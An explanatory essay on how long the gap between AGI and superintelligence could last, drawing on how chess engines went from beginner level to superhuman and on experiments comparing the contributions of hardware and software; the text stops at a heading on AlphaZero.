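# From AGI to superintelligence: how long the gap could last, and what the history of chess engines shows

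## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how the chess argument runs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far better than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all of them. Most forecasts in this field are about when the first AGI will arrive. Estimates of how long it would then take to reach the first superintelligence range from days to many decades.

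One argument that the gap between AGI and superintelligence could last decades starts from chess. Computers took roughly two decades (21 years, on one count) to go from competent play to being better than every human player, and chess is a small, well-defined problem compared with everything else people do with their minds. A machine of ordinary human ability might therefore stay near the human level for a long time. The strength of this argument depends on how AGI and superintelligence are defined, because changing either definition changes the length of the gap.

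### The two ends of the gap

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so at least ten times faster. Such a group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation.

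They also limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the bar would rise as people's tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. A system as good as a human expert at everything, but no better, falls between the two definitions. Programs such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go but useless at anything else, meet neither definition.

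Both definitions require a broad range of abilities, and AI does not improve at all of them evenly. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are. The remaining gap to superintelligence then depends on the abilities that are last to become superhuman.

The same course of AI progress can give very different gaps between AGI and superintelligence, depending on how the two are defined. Suppose that AI reaches the median human level on most tasks in 2030, matches individual experts at nearly everything in 2032, far exceeds every single person in most professions in 2034, and outperforms whole research fields in 2040. By DeepMind's definitions, the gap is ten years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, uses a lower upper bar. Its survey, from 2012 and 2013, asked experts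 about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". By that standard, the gap is four years. If the gap is counted from expert level instead of median level, it is eight years with DeepMind's upper bar and two with Müller and Bostrom's.

Real forecasts show the same sensitivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later.

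### Takeoff, and two meanings of "slow"

"Takeoff" is the rise of AI from human level to superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last: minutes to days for a fast one, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the chapter. He reasoned that the effort going into AI would grow sharply once machines supplied much of it, while further improvement would probably not get harder. The guide finds this reasoning unconvincing. In Bostrom's terms, the chess argument is that a slow takeoff is possible.

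Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition in 2018 based on economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, an ordinary rate for the world economy, a doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff means growth several times faster than normal. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and prospects of AI, presents this definition alongside Bostrom's. It also looks for past cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period up to four times as long, and finds two apparent ones, both before 3000 BC and both based on sparse data.

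*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses a small model to show how quick a "slow" takeoff can be. Suppose AI can fully substitute for human workers, human output stays at 1 unit a year, and AI output triples every year. When AI output reaches 1 unit, the total is 2. A year later AI produces 3 units and the total is 4, which is the first doubling within one year. Four years before the total reached 2, AI produced about 0.01 units and the total was barely above 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, those four years contain a full doubling, so Christiano's condition holds. Yet AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did. By then the economy would have grown far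 too little to have doubled, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Two people can therefore both predict a slow takeoff with very different timelines in mind. One might expect AGI to work alongside people for thirty years before anything surpasses them. The other might expect four years of extraordinary growth and a superintelligence soon afterwards, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. They are also measuring different things. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish a "capabilities takeoff", or how quickly AI itself improves, from an "impact takeoff", or how quickly its effect on the world grows.

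People also confuse slow takeoff with smooth takeoff. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, another LessWrong post, argues that a smooth takeoff could well be shorter in calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of only near the end. One reader replied that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others, and preferred to name a start, an end and a number of years. That is clearly the better practice for the chess argument, since its evidence is a count of years between two milestones.

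### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument for a short gap comes from the statistician Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He starts from a machine well above the median human, so his argument mostly leaves out the progress from AGI to that level. He also doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be, since each round of redesign might take a week or ten years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who quotes Good's paragraph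 at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the speed as an open problem about the returns a machine would get from using its intelligence to improve itself.

### The argument from chess

Yudkowsky also held that the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny on any scale that includes mice, so a rising AI would cross it quickly. In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015), the researcher Katja Grace compared this kind of intuition with the record of game-playing programs. She asked how long AI would need to get from normal human level to Einstein's level, and observed that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. She reasoned that if narrow AI is usually slow to cross the human range (the span of skill at a task from a human beginner to the best human), general AI will probably take some time as well. *Where The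 Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, found Grace's data "overall very convincing" and looked for ways to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's intuition.

Grace started her count at beginners. The two-decade version starts it later, when engines already played competently, and runs as follows:

1. Chess engines took about two decades to get from early competent play to superhuman play.
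2. General intelligence is no easier than chess to raise from human level to far above it.
3. Therefore the gap between AGI and superintelligence could last decades.

The first premise is historical. It bears on AGI only if an early competent engine corresponds to a system at the median human level and a superhuman engine to a superintelligence, and if chess is a fair sample. Grace noted that Go, backgammon and poker programs had improved gradually too, but that these games resemble one another enough that they "could easily all be exceptions". A reader of her post argued that, because the best chess players are both talented and very highly trained, the distance between them and a beginner may reflect practice more than general intelligence.

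The argument has to assume that hardware, money, ideas and researchers will arrive about as fast as they did for chess, because its second premise compares difficulty while its conclusion is about time. If they arrive much faster, the harder task may not take longer. Good's machines would add to the supply of researchers, since they would do the design work themselves.

A single slow precedent like chess may be enough to make a long gap between AGI and superintelligence credible, but we would need some reason to think chess is typical before calling a long gap likely.

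### Measuring playing strength: the Elo rating

Testing the first premise requires a measure of how strong a player is, and chess has an unusually good one. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two players' numbers into a predicted result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

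A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated 2400 facing one rated 2000, the exponent is −400/400 = −1, so the stronger player's expected score, E_A, is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that player should collect about 91 points, for instance from 82 wins and 18 draws. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less.

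AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882, so the human range spans about 2,100 points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, gives the best engine of 2024 a rating of 3643. That is 761 points above Carlsen's record, which the formula converts to an expected score of 98.8% for the engine. This figure needs some caution because ratings are comparable only among players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents, and the engine's rating comes from a list of computer programs while Carlsen's comes from tournaments between people.

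Elo points also have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call a 2800 player twice as good as a 1400 player. But a given lead, such as 400 points, implies the same expected score anywhere on the scale. General intelligence has no equally well-tested scale, which is one reason it is hard to check how the milestones are matched.

### Measuring the inputs: effective compute

The assumption about pace requires a measure of the inputs to AI progress. Researchers often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Suppose a company doubles its stock of chips and, in the same year, finds a training method that reaches the same result with a third of the computation. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6, so it can now do what would have taken six times its original number of chips under the old method.

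Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth in effective compute for the field as a whole by multiplying three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 because each factor is uncertain, and note that other published estimates are higher. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but they leave open whether capabilities would grow exponentially, linearly or somewhere in between.

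Grace saw that the chess comparison depends heavily on this exchange rate. By her figures, chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. She very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Because size correlates only weakly with intelligence, that corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence, which one author on chess talent had guessed to be worth 300 points. She called every step in this estimate problematic.

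The length of the gap still depends heavily on whether general AI's progress is closer to the chess rate or the brain rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles a little more than three times a year. At the chess rate, that would add 100 to 200 points a year, and crossing the 2,100 points of the human range would take one to two decades. At the brain rate, it would take about two years. These figures are not forecasts, because they treat every gain in effective compute as if it were extra hardware or extra brain.

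## What the chess record shows and where the 21 years come from

Chess programs took between 9 and 49 years to become better than every human, depending on which programs mark the start and end of the period. The 21-year figure falls within that range. From the late 1960s on, the record is based mostly on games between programs and people, but the earliest ratings are little better than guesses.

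### From the first program to the first grandmaster

In 1951 Alan Turing published a program, developed only on paper, that could play a full game. The first complete program to run on a computer was Alex Bernstein's at IBM, from about 1957. It is usually rated at about 800, the level of a human beginner. AI Impacts took that number from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find his source. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, dates the rating to 1956 and gives no source. AI Impacts also found a 2002 chart that rates a machine above 1000 in around 1950, before any complete program existed. The start of the record could therefore easily be wrong by a few hundred points, but it does suggest that machines could play like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all.

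Ratings from real tournaments begin with Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. In 1967 it beat a player rated 1510 in the Massachusetts championship, the first time a computer had won a game in a human tournament. By the end of 1968 it had a rating of 1529, and the average member of the US Chess Federation stood near 1500. (American ratings of that period run about 100 points higher than international ones.)

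In July 1976 Chess 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, entered the section for players rated 1600 to 1799 at the Paul Masson tournament in California and won all five games. *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (Wall, 2020) gives it a rating of 1579 before the event and 1722 after it. Its performance rating, which reflects only that tournament, was 1950. The program's three ratings from that weekend therefore differ by up to 371 points.

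Progress was quicker after that. By 1978 the successor Chess 4.7 had a rating of 2030 after 31 tournament games. It then lost a match to David Levy, though it won one game. Levy, an international master, had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, earned a master's rating of 2258 in 1981.

The first wins against grandmasters came in 1988. In September HiTech, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Arnold Denker in a four-game match. Denker held the grandmaster title, but his rating was only 2300. Two months later Deep Thought beat the much stronger Bent Larsen in a tournament and finished with a performance rating of 2745 on the American scale. But the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won both games of a match against Deep Thought in 1989.

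### When engines passed the best humans

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, and many histories date superhuman chess from that match, including AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. But AI Impacts' study of the human range uses 2006, because winning a match doesn't prove a higher rating. The later date seems better supported. The 1997 match was tied after five games, so Kasparov would have won it by the same score if he had won the sixth. Deep Blue also played too few games for a reliable rating. Moravec puts it at "over 2700", while *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 forum post, puts it at 2900 but calls that figure "a bit arbitrarily set".

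For several years afterwards, the best players could still match top engines at normal tournament speed. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3, but it built its lead in fast games, and Anand outscored it in the two slow ones. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, under conditions that favoured him, and Kasparov drew two matches against other engines in 2003. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. A year later Kramnik, the reigning world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz.

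Kasparov had first lost a slow game to a computer in 1996, so engines and the best humans could beat each other for about nine years. The change was just as gradual against a broader field of players. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague, held every year from 1986 to 1997, matched equal numbers of people and computers. Computers took 46% of the points in the first tournament, exactly half in 1994, and more than half in each of the last three, even though the human players had become stronger.

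AI Impacts gets its date of 2006 from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes a rating list. Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list that year, when the highest human rating until then was Kasparov's 2851. On the July 2020 list (SSDF 2020), the same program is rated 2908 after 933 games, with a margin of error of about 25 points. That is clearly above Kasparov's record, but it exceeds the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014 by only about the margin of error.

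The bigger uncertainty is how to match computer ratings to human ratings. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records that the association lowered its whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total, to match human ratings. In 2000 it subtracted another 100 points because the top programs looked too strong relative to humans. The best rating on the list rose by a little under 60 points a year between 1984 and 2006, so a 100-point correction moves the estimated date at which engines passed the best humans by nearly two years.

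### Two ways to get 21 years

The 21-year count has no obvious original author, but two pairs of dates produce it.

The 21 years, in fact slightly less, run from Chess 4.5's tournament win, which its co-author Slate (2020) dates to 24–25 July 1976, to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997. Both dates are solid, but the choice of starting point is harder to defend. Chess 4.5 entered the tournament with a rating only 50 points above the one Mac Hack VI had reached eight years earlier, so 1976 is the year a program first won a human tournament more than the year programs became competent.

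The other pair of years comes from the Swedish list. *A closer look at chess scalings* notes that the list begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer rated 1631, and that Shredder 9 "surpassed human levels" by 2005. The paper doesn't state the interval, which is 21 years. Both dates are debatable. The list began in 1984, but supercomputers had exceeded the Super Constellation's rating years earlier. In *SSDF COMMENTS*, the association's commentary, Karlsson gives Shredder 9 a rating of 2821 after 704 games, 30 points short of Kasparov's record. Using Rybka as the endpoint instead makes the interval 22 years.

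The table gives the number of years from each possible start to each possible end.

| Start | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | Shredder 9 at 2821 (2005) | Rybka 1.2 at 2902 (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete program, about 800 (1957) | 40 | 48 | 49 |
| Mac Hack VI at 1529 (1968) | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Chess 4.5 wins a human tournament (1976) | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| Novag Super Constellation at 1631 (1984) | 13 | 21 | 22 |
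| First wins against grandmasters (1988) | 9 | 17 | 18 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between published counts comes from these choices. Grace gives four decades, and *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives "fifty years or so" for the same progression. Both counts are in the top row, but they use different end points.

The two 21-year intervals match partly because each compares machines within one class of hardware. Chess 4.5 and Deep Blue both ran on the most powerful machines of their day, while the Super Constellation and Shredder 9 ran on hardware that ordinary people could buy. Consumer machines reached each level about eight years after the supercomputers did. Within either class, going from a rating of about 1600 to roughly the level of the world champion took about two decades, so 21 years is a fair summary for that range. Intervals that cross from one class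 to the other, such as the 13 years from the Super Constellation to Deep Blue, combine progress in programs with a move to a far more expensive computer.

### Which interval resembles the gap

To use these numbers, we have to decide which chess player corresponds to AGI and which to superintelligence. The median human, who sets the level for AGI, hardly plays chess, so programs probably reached that level in the 1950s. If AGI should instead match the typical person who practises a skill, the nearest equivalent is the average tournament player, whom Mac Hack VI matched in 1968. Both 21-year counts start after 1968, though with programs only slightly stronger than Mac Hack VI.

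They also end too early, because even Müller and Bostrom's lower bar for superintelligence requires a system to greatly surpass every human, and Deep Blue won a match by only one point. So the gap corresponds to the time chess engines took to get from an average player's level to the champion's, plus the time they took to get from there to far beyond any champion.

How long the second stretch took depends on what counts as "far beyond". One possible threshold is a rating of 3282, which is 400 points above Carlsen's record and gives an expected score of 91% against him. The best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. At a constant rate, it would have reached 3282 in about 2014. By this rough estimate, engines took about eight years to go from slightly better than the best human to that threshold.

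A stricter test gives the human more time to think than the engine. The developers of Stockfish 11, then the strongest engine for ordinary computers, estimated that it would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours for the game, the engine would have about seven seconds. That easily meets the requirement of ten times human speed in DeepMind's definition. The estimate does not cover a match against a large team of grandmasters with years to prepare.

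Adding the two stretches gives about 46 years, from Mac Hack VI in 1968 to a 400-point lead in 2014. A careful version of the chess argument therefore suggests a gap longer than 21 years. But the first AGI will probably be uneven, and already superhuman at many tasks. If that makes it more like the engines that first beat grandmasters in 1988, the interval is 26 years. Counting from AI that already equals the best human experts leaves only the last eight years. All of these intervals depend on how quickly chess engines got better hardware and software, and AGI may get both much faster.

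### Progress beyond the best humans

Engines did not slow down much when they reached the level of the best humans. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by a little under 60 points a year before 2006 and by about 47 a year from then to 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the list between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The largest was equal to about four years and came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a new version of Rybka at the same time. Nothing in the ratings marks the point where engines overtook people. Whatever made progress in chess slow had little to do with the human maximum, which counts against the version of the slow view in which AI catches up with the best humans and then stays near their level for a long time.

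Engines are still improving. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, measured a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, and those of Stockfish 19 measured up to 44 more in September. Pohl (2026), who runs long test matches between engines, finds smaller gains. On his list, Stockfish rose from 3811 to 3905 between June 2023 and September 2026, about 30 points a year. That may reflect a real slowdown, although his conditions differ from those of the Swedish list. Engines this strong mostly draw with each other, which leaves a better engine less room to pull ahead. In Pohl's 39,000 games, 63% were draws, even though he uses openings chosen to make draws less likely. In 2020, AI Impacts knew of no particular upper limit to chess performance.

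Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because they no longer have a firm connection to human ratings. He gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3875. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) reports the same engine at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for forms of chess with altered starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from any of these ratings therefore does not give an exact measure of the gap.

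Still, a common estimate is a lead of around 800 points, which leaves the weaker player an expected score of about 1%. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum essay, describes this as odds of 100 to 1 against Carlsen at his peak. It adds that Carlsen's one point would almost certainly come from two draws. Over 101 games, then, he would lose 99 and draw two.

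Handicap games test the lead more directly, because people actually play them. In 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, narrowly beat Rybka when it started a pawn down and let him move first. In 2020 the engine Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, a two-pawn start in eight 15-minute games, and won five and drew three. The same year, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight. The opponents and time limits differed, so the comparison is loose, but apparently by 2020 an engine could give a top player two pawns and still win, while a knight was too much to give a grandmaster.

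### What Stockfish still gets wrong

Even with this lead, Stockfish misjudges some positions that a person can assess at a glance. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can draw by moving the king back and forth. Players call such a position a fortress.

Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. The engine relies on searching many moves ahead, and it counts the extra pieces as an advantage until the search reaches the draw. The draw comes only under the fifty-move rule, after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The essay's author also ran into this problem in an ordinary puzzle, where he and a friend correctly saw, ten moves into their calculation, that a fortress would hold. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network,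 does no better on these positions.

A reader of the essay replied that the weakness remains mainly because it barely reduces playing strength. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing many games between versions of the engine, and code that recognises fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The reader thought it would not be hard to build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the problem. The author agreed that the fortress problem could probably be fixed, but thought there was a deeper limitation. Some composed chess problems run for a couple of hundred moves, and a person can solve them by seeing that every move is forced, while an engine has too many alternatives to search.

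The essay concludes that an AI could overpower people without being better than them at everything. The blind spots also matter for the length of the gap, which depends on whether superintelligence has to be better than people at all tasks. Engines had achieved superhuman chess by about 2006 if that means winning against anyone, but if it means judging every position at least as well as people do, they had still not achieved it two decades later, though perhaps nobody was trying very hard. Defining superintelligence as superiority on virtually all tasks allows for a few such exceptions. If the definition allowed none, the gap could last for years after AI had surpassed people in every way that mattered in practice.

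### What one case can show

Chess programs spent decades within the human range, which is enough to refute the claim that AI always crosses it quickly. For years the best program played at the level of an average club player, and later, for years, it played at master level but lost to grandmasters. Programs already played at a respectable human level in 1980, long before any was superhuman.

But we can't learn from one interval how much such intervals vary. The chess record is compatible with a gap of two years between AGI and superintelligence, or a gap of sixty. Chess may also be a poor model for AGI. Mac Hack VI came from a student, Chess 4.5 grew out of a project by graduate students, and HiTech came from a university team, so for much of the period few people were working on the problem. And no chess engine, however strong, could take over the work of designing its successor.

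Even within chess, progress in one period was a poor guide to progress in the next. Wall observes that when Chess 4.5 appeared in 1976, programs had gained less than 200 rating points in ten years. At that rate, a computer would have needed another sixty years to challenge the world champion, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 21 years after Chess 4.5 appeared.

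## Experiments on what made chess engines stronger

Chess engines improved because computers got faster and because people wrote better programs. Rating lists combine the two effects, since each year's best program usually ran on that year's machines. Testers can separate them by slowing new engines down and giving old ones faster hardware. How much each contributed matters for predicting how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence could last, because computing power for AI now grows much faster than it did for chess.

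### A modern engine on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern engine would have played on the computers of the 1990s. He ran 10,000 matches pitting Stockfish 8, from 2016, against slower versions of itself and against older engines with known ratings. To simulate older hardware, he capped the number of positions the engine could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which processors could have examined that many at tournament speed.

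Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at the speed of a 2019 computer and about 3000 at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common home computer in 1997. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2850, only at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop chip from 1994. With better software, then, an ordinary personal computer could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for some ability already exists but programs don't use it well. He put the overhang in chess at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. A better program can then raise performance sharply without new machines. Hippke was thinking of AGI, which may take far more computing power to build than to run. Once it existed, many copies could run on computers people already owned.

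Even in chess the overhang had limits. On machines as slow as the 386s of the late 1980s, Stockfish's advantage over the programs of the day shrank, because no program can do much when it searches so few positions. Hippke also let the engine use more memory than old computers had. Modern engines owe part of their strength to large computers, which their developers used to play enormous numbers of test games to improve them. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but probably could not have developed it on the machines of the time.

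Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021 and published the details in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started Stockfish 8 from a known rating of 3302, at 17.5 million positions per move, and played it against itself with half the thinking time, repeating the halving twelve times. This time he concluded that the engine would have needed a computer from 1997, not 1994, to reach Kasparov's level. Real engines on personal computers reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was still around ten years.

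Hippke's own benchmarks seem to fit the earlier date better. In the new results, matching Kasparov takes roughly 83,000 positions per move, or 3,700 a second at 22.5 seconds a move. Hippke lists a 1989 computer that reached 1,000 positions a second and a 1995 computer that reached 6,200. Both dates also depend on the assumption that ratings from a list of engines apply to people, though an error of 100 points would change the required speed by less than a factor of two.

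*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second. In one second, Deep Blue therefore examined over two thousand times as many positions as Stockfish 8 would have needed for a whole move.

### Old engines on new computers

Christiano also asked for the reverse test, offering prizes of up to $10,000 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Running a new engine on old hardware measures the gain from better software, because it shows how much less computing the new engine needs to do the job the old one was designed for. Running an old engine on new hardware measures the gains from better software and better adaptation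 together. Christiano wanted to tell them apart to learn how quickly software might improve if AI took over the research.

For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, from one of the strongest engine families of the 1980s and 1990s, on a modern computer and had it play Stockfish overnight. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Fast hardware clearly wasn't enough to make the old engine competitive, but the result doesn't show how far behind it was, because a rating can't be measured for a player that never scores.

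A match between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, gave better numbers. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and software the equivalent of five, so hardware accounted for three eighths of the improvement.

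Hippke measured the gains in rating points instead. Eight times as much computing power raised version 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379 points between the two versions on an independent rating list, and 30% of the 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests. He concluded that hardware explains 30–50% of the progress and software the rest. These percentages compare the hardware gain with the software gain alone, not with total progress, because the ratings compare the versions on equal hardware. But counting in doublings gives a similar answer. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in slower games.

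*Komodo 8* (Albert Silver, 2014), an article for the chess software company ChessBase, describes a smaller test. Silver had heard two strong players say that all the progress in engines over the past ten years came from faster computers. He ran Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, an engine from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a very small sample, ChessBase sells Komodo, and one reader doubted that a 2006 program could make full use of a 2014 processor. Still, the older engine lost despite a speed advantage of more than five doublings.

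### What each doubling was worth

The benefit of faster hardware depends on how fast the hardware already is. The table shows how many rating points two engines gained when they could examine twice as many positions per move. The Stockfish 8 figures are Hippke's, and those for Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, come from an earlier experiment he added in the discussion of *A closer look at chess scalings*.

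| Positions per move (thousands) | Gain for Houdini 3 | Gain for Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 303 | – |
| 4 to 8 | 280 | 335 |
| 8 to 16 | 237 | 201 |
| 16 to 32 | 208 | 277 |
| 32 to 64 | 179 | 86 |
| 64 to 128 | 156 | 175 |
| 128 to 256 | 136 | 53 |
| 256 to 512 | 134 | 67 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 115 | 108 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 93 | 35 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 79 | 28 |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | – | 20 |
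| 8,192 to 16,384 | – | 14 |

The Stockfish column is noisy, partly because Hippke played only about 100 games for some steps. Its position counts are also up to 7% higher than the table shows. But both engines gained around 300 points from an early doubling and far less from a late one. Some of the decline in gains at the top is probably because strong engines draw many of their games against each other.

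Even if every doubling of computing power added the same number of rating points, computing power would have to grow exponentially for ratings to rise in a straight line. An engine looks ahead through a branching tree of moves, so each further turn multiplies the work but only adds to the engine's strength. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, where looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six turns ahead takes a million.

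*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that chess engines, which can skip many bad moves, need about a sixfold increase in speed to search one turn further ahead. It also reports tests of the program Belle in the 1970s, in which each extra turn added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points in that range.

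Thompson and colleagues reach nearly the same rate from the historical record. Across 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. They write the relationship as a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R = a + 242 × log₁₀(C)

Here R is the rating, C is computing power and a is a constant. The computing power that engines used grew by an average of 38% a year. Since log₁₀(1.38) is about 0.14, the formula gives a gain of 242 × 0.14, or about 34 points a year. The actual gain averaged 37.6 points a year. In the same study, predictions of temperature and of protein structure also improved by roughly equal steps for each tenfold increase in computing power.

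The historical line stayed fairly straight because new software made up for the shrinking gains each engine gets from extra speed. As machines got faster, programmers found better ways to use them, so each generation of engines could still improve at speeds where the previous generation had little left to gain.

The Elo scale is logarithmic, so the steady growth in chess engines' ratings means exponential growth in their odds of winning. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that ratings for the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago rose with the logarithm of computing power. They point out that the odds of winning therefore rise as a power of computing power. By the formula above, ten times the computing power multiplies a chess engine's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. We don't know whether ratings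 or odds are the better guide to general intelligence, and the answer makes a large difference to how long the gap would last.

### Why estimates of hardware's share disagree

Published estimates of hardware's share of chess engine progress range from about 30% to 88%. The highest is from Thompson and colleagues. Grace found the evidence very noisy but consistent with about half. Hippke guessed 30% before running a match between Stockfish versions, and the match gave an estimate of 30–50%.

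The 88% measures how closely ratings followed computing power. Software was improving over the same decades, so a statistical fit with computing power as its only input attributes much of the programmers' contribution to hardware. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing makes programs better, which is true but doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from computing. Hippke's slowed-down engine gained hundreds of points over its predecessors on equal hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a software share of only 12%.

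The importance of software also depends on the level of play. A better program saves a certain amount of computing at the level of a 1990s engine, but software looks far more important at the level of a modern engine, which the old program may need an impossible amount of computing to match. Christiano wanted to isolate this effect, the adaptation of software to bigger computers. Ratings can also mislead because matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences, which is how the same ten versions of Stockfish could be worth 631 points on one measure and 379 on another.

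It is reasonable to credit hardware and software with about half each of the improvement in chess engines, but their contributions were not independent. Something similar seems to hold for modern AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a range of improvements to the design of AI models. Most gave small savings in computing that were the same at every scale. Together, these savings reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, and they made up under 10% of the total improvement that the study estimated for the largest models of 2025. Most of the remaining savings grow with the size of the model. If that is right, a good part of the progress people attribute to better algorithms depends on companies also buying more computers.

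### AlphaZero: from random play to superhuman in four hours

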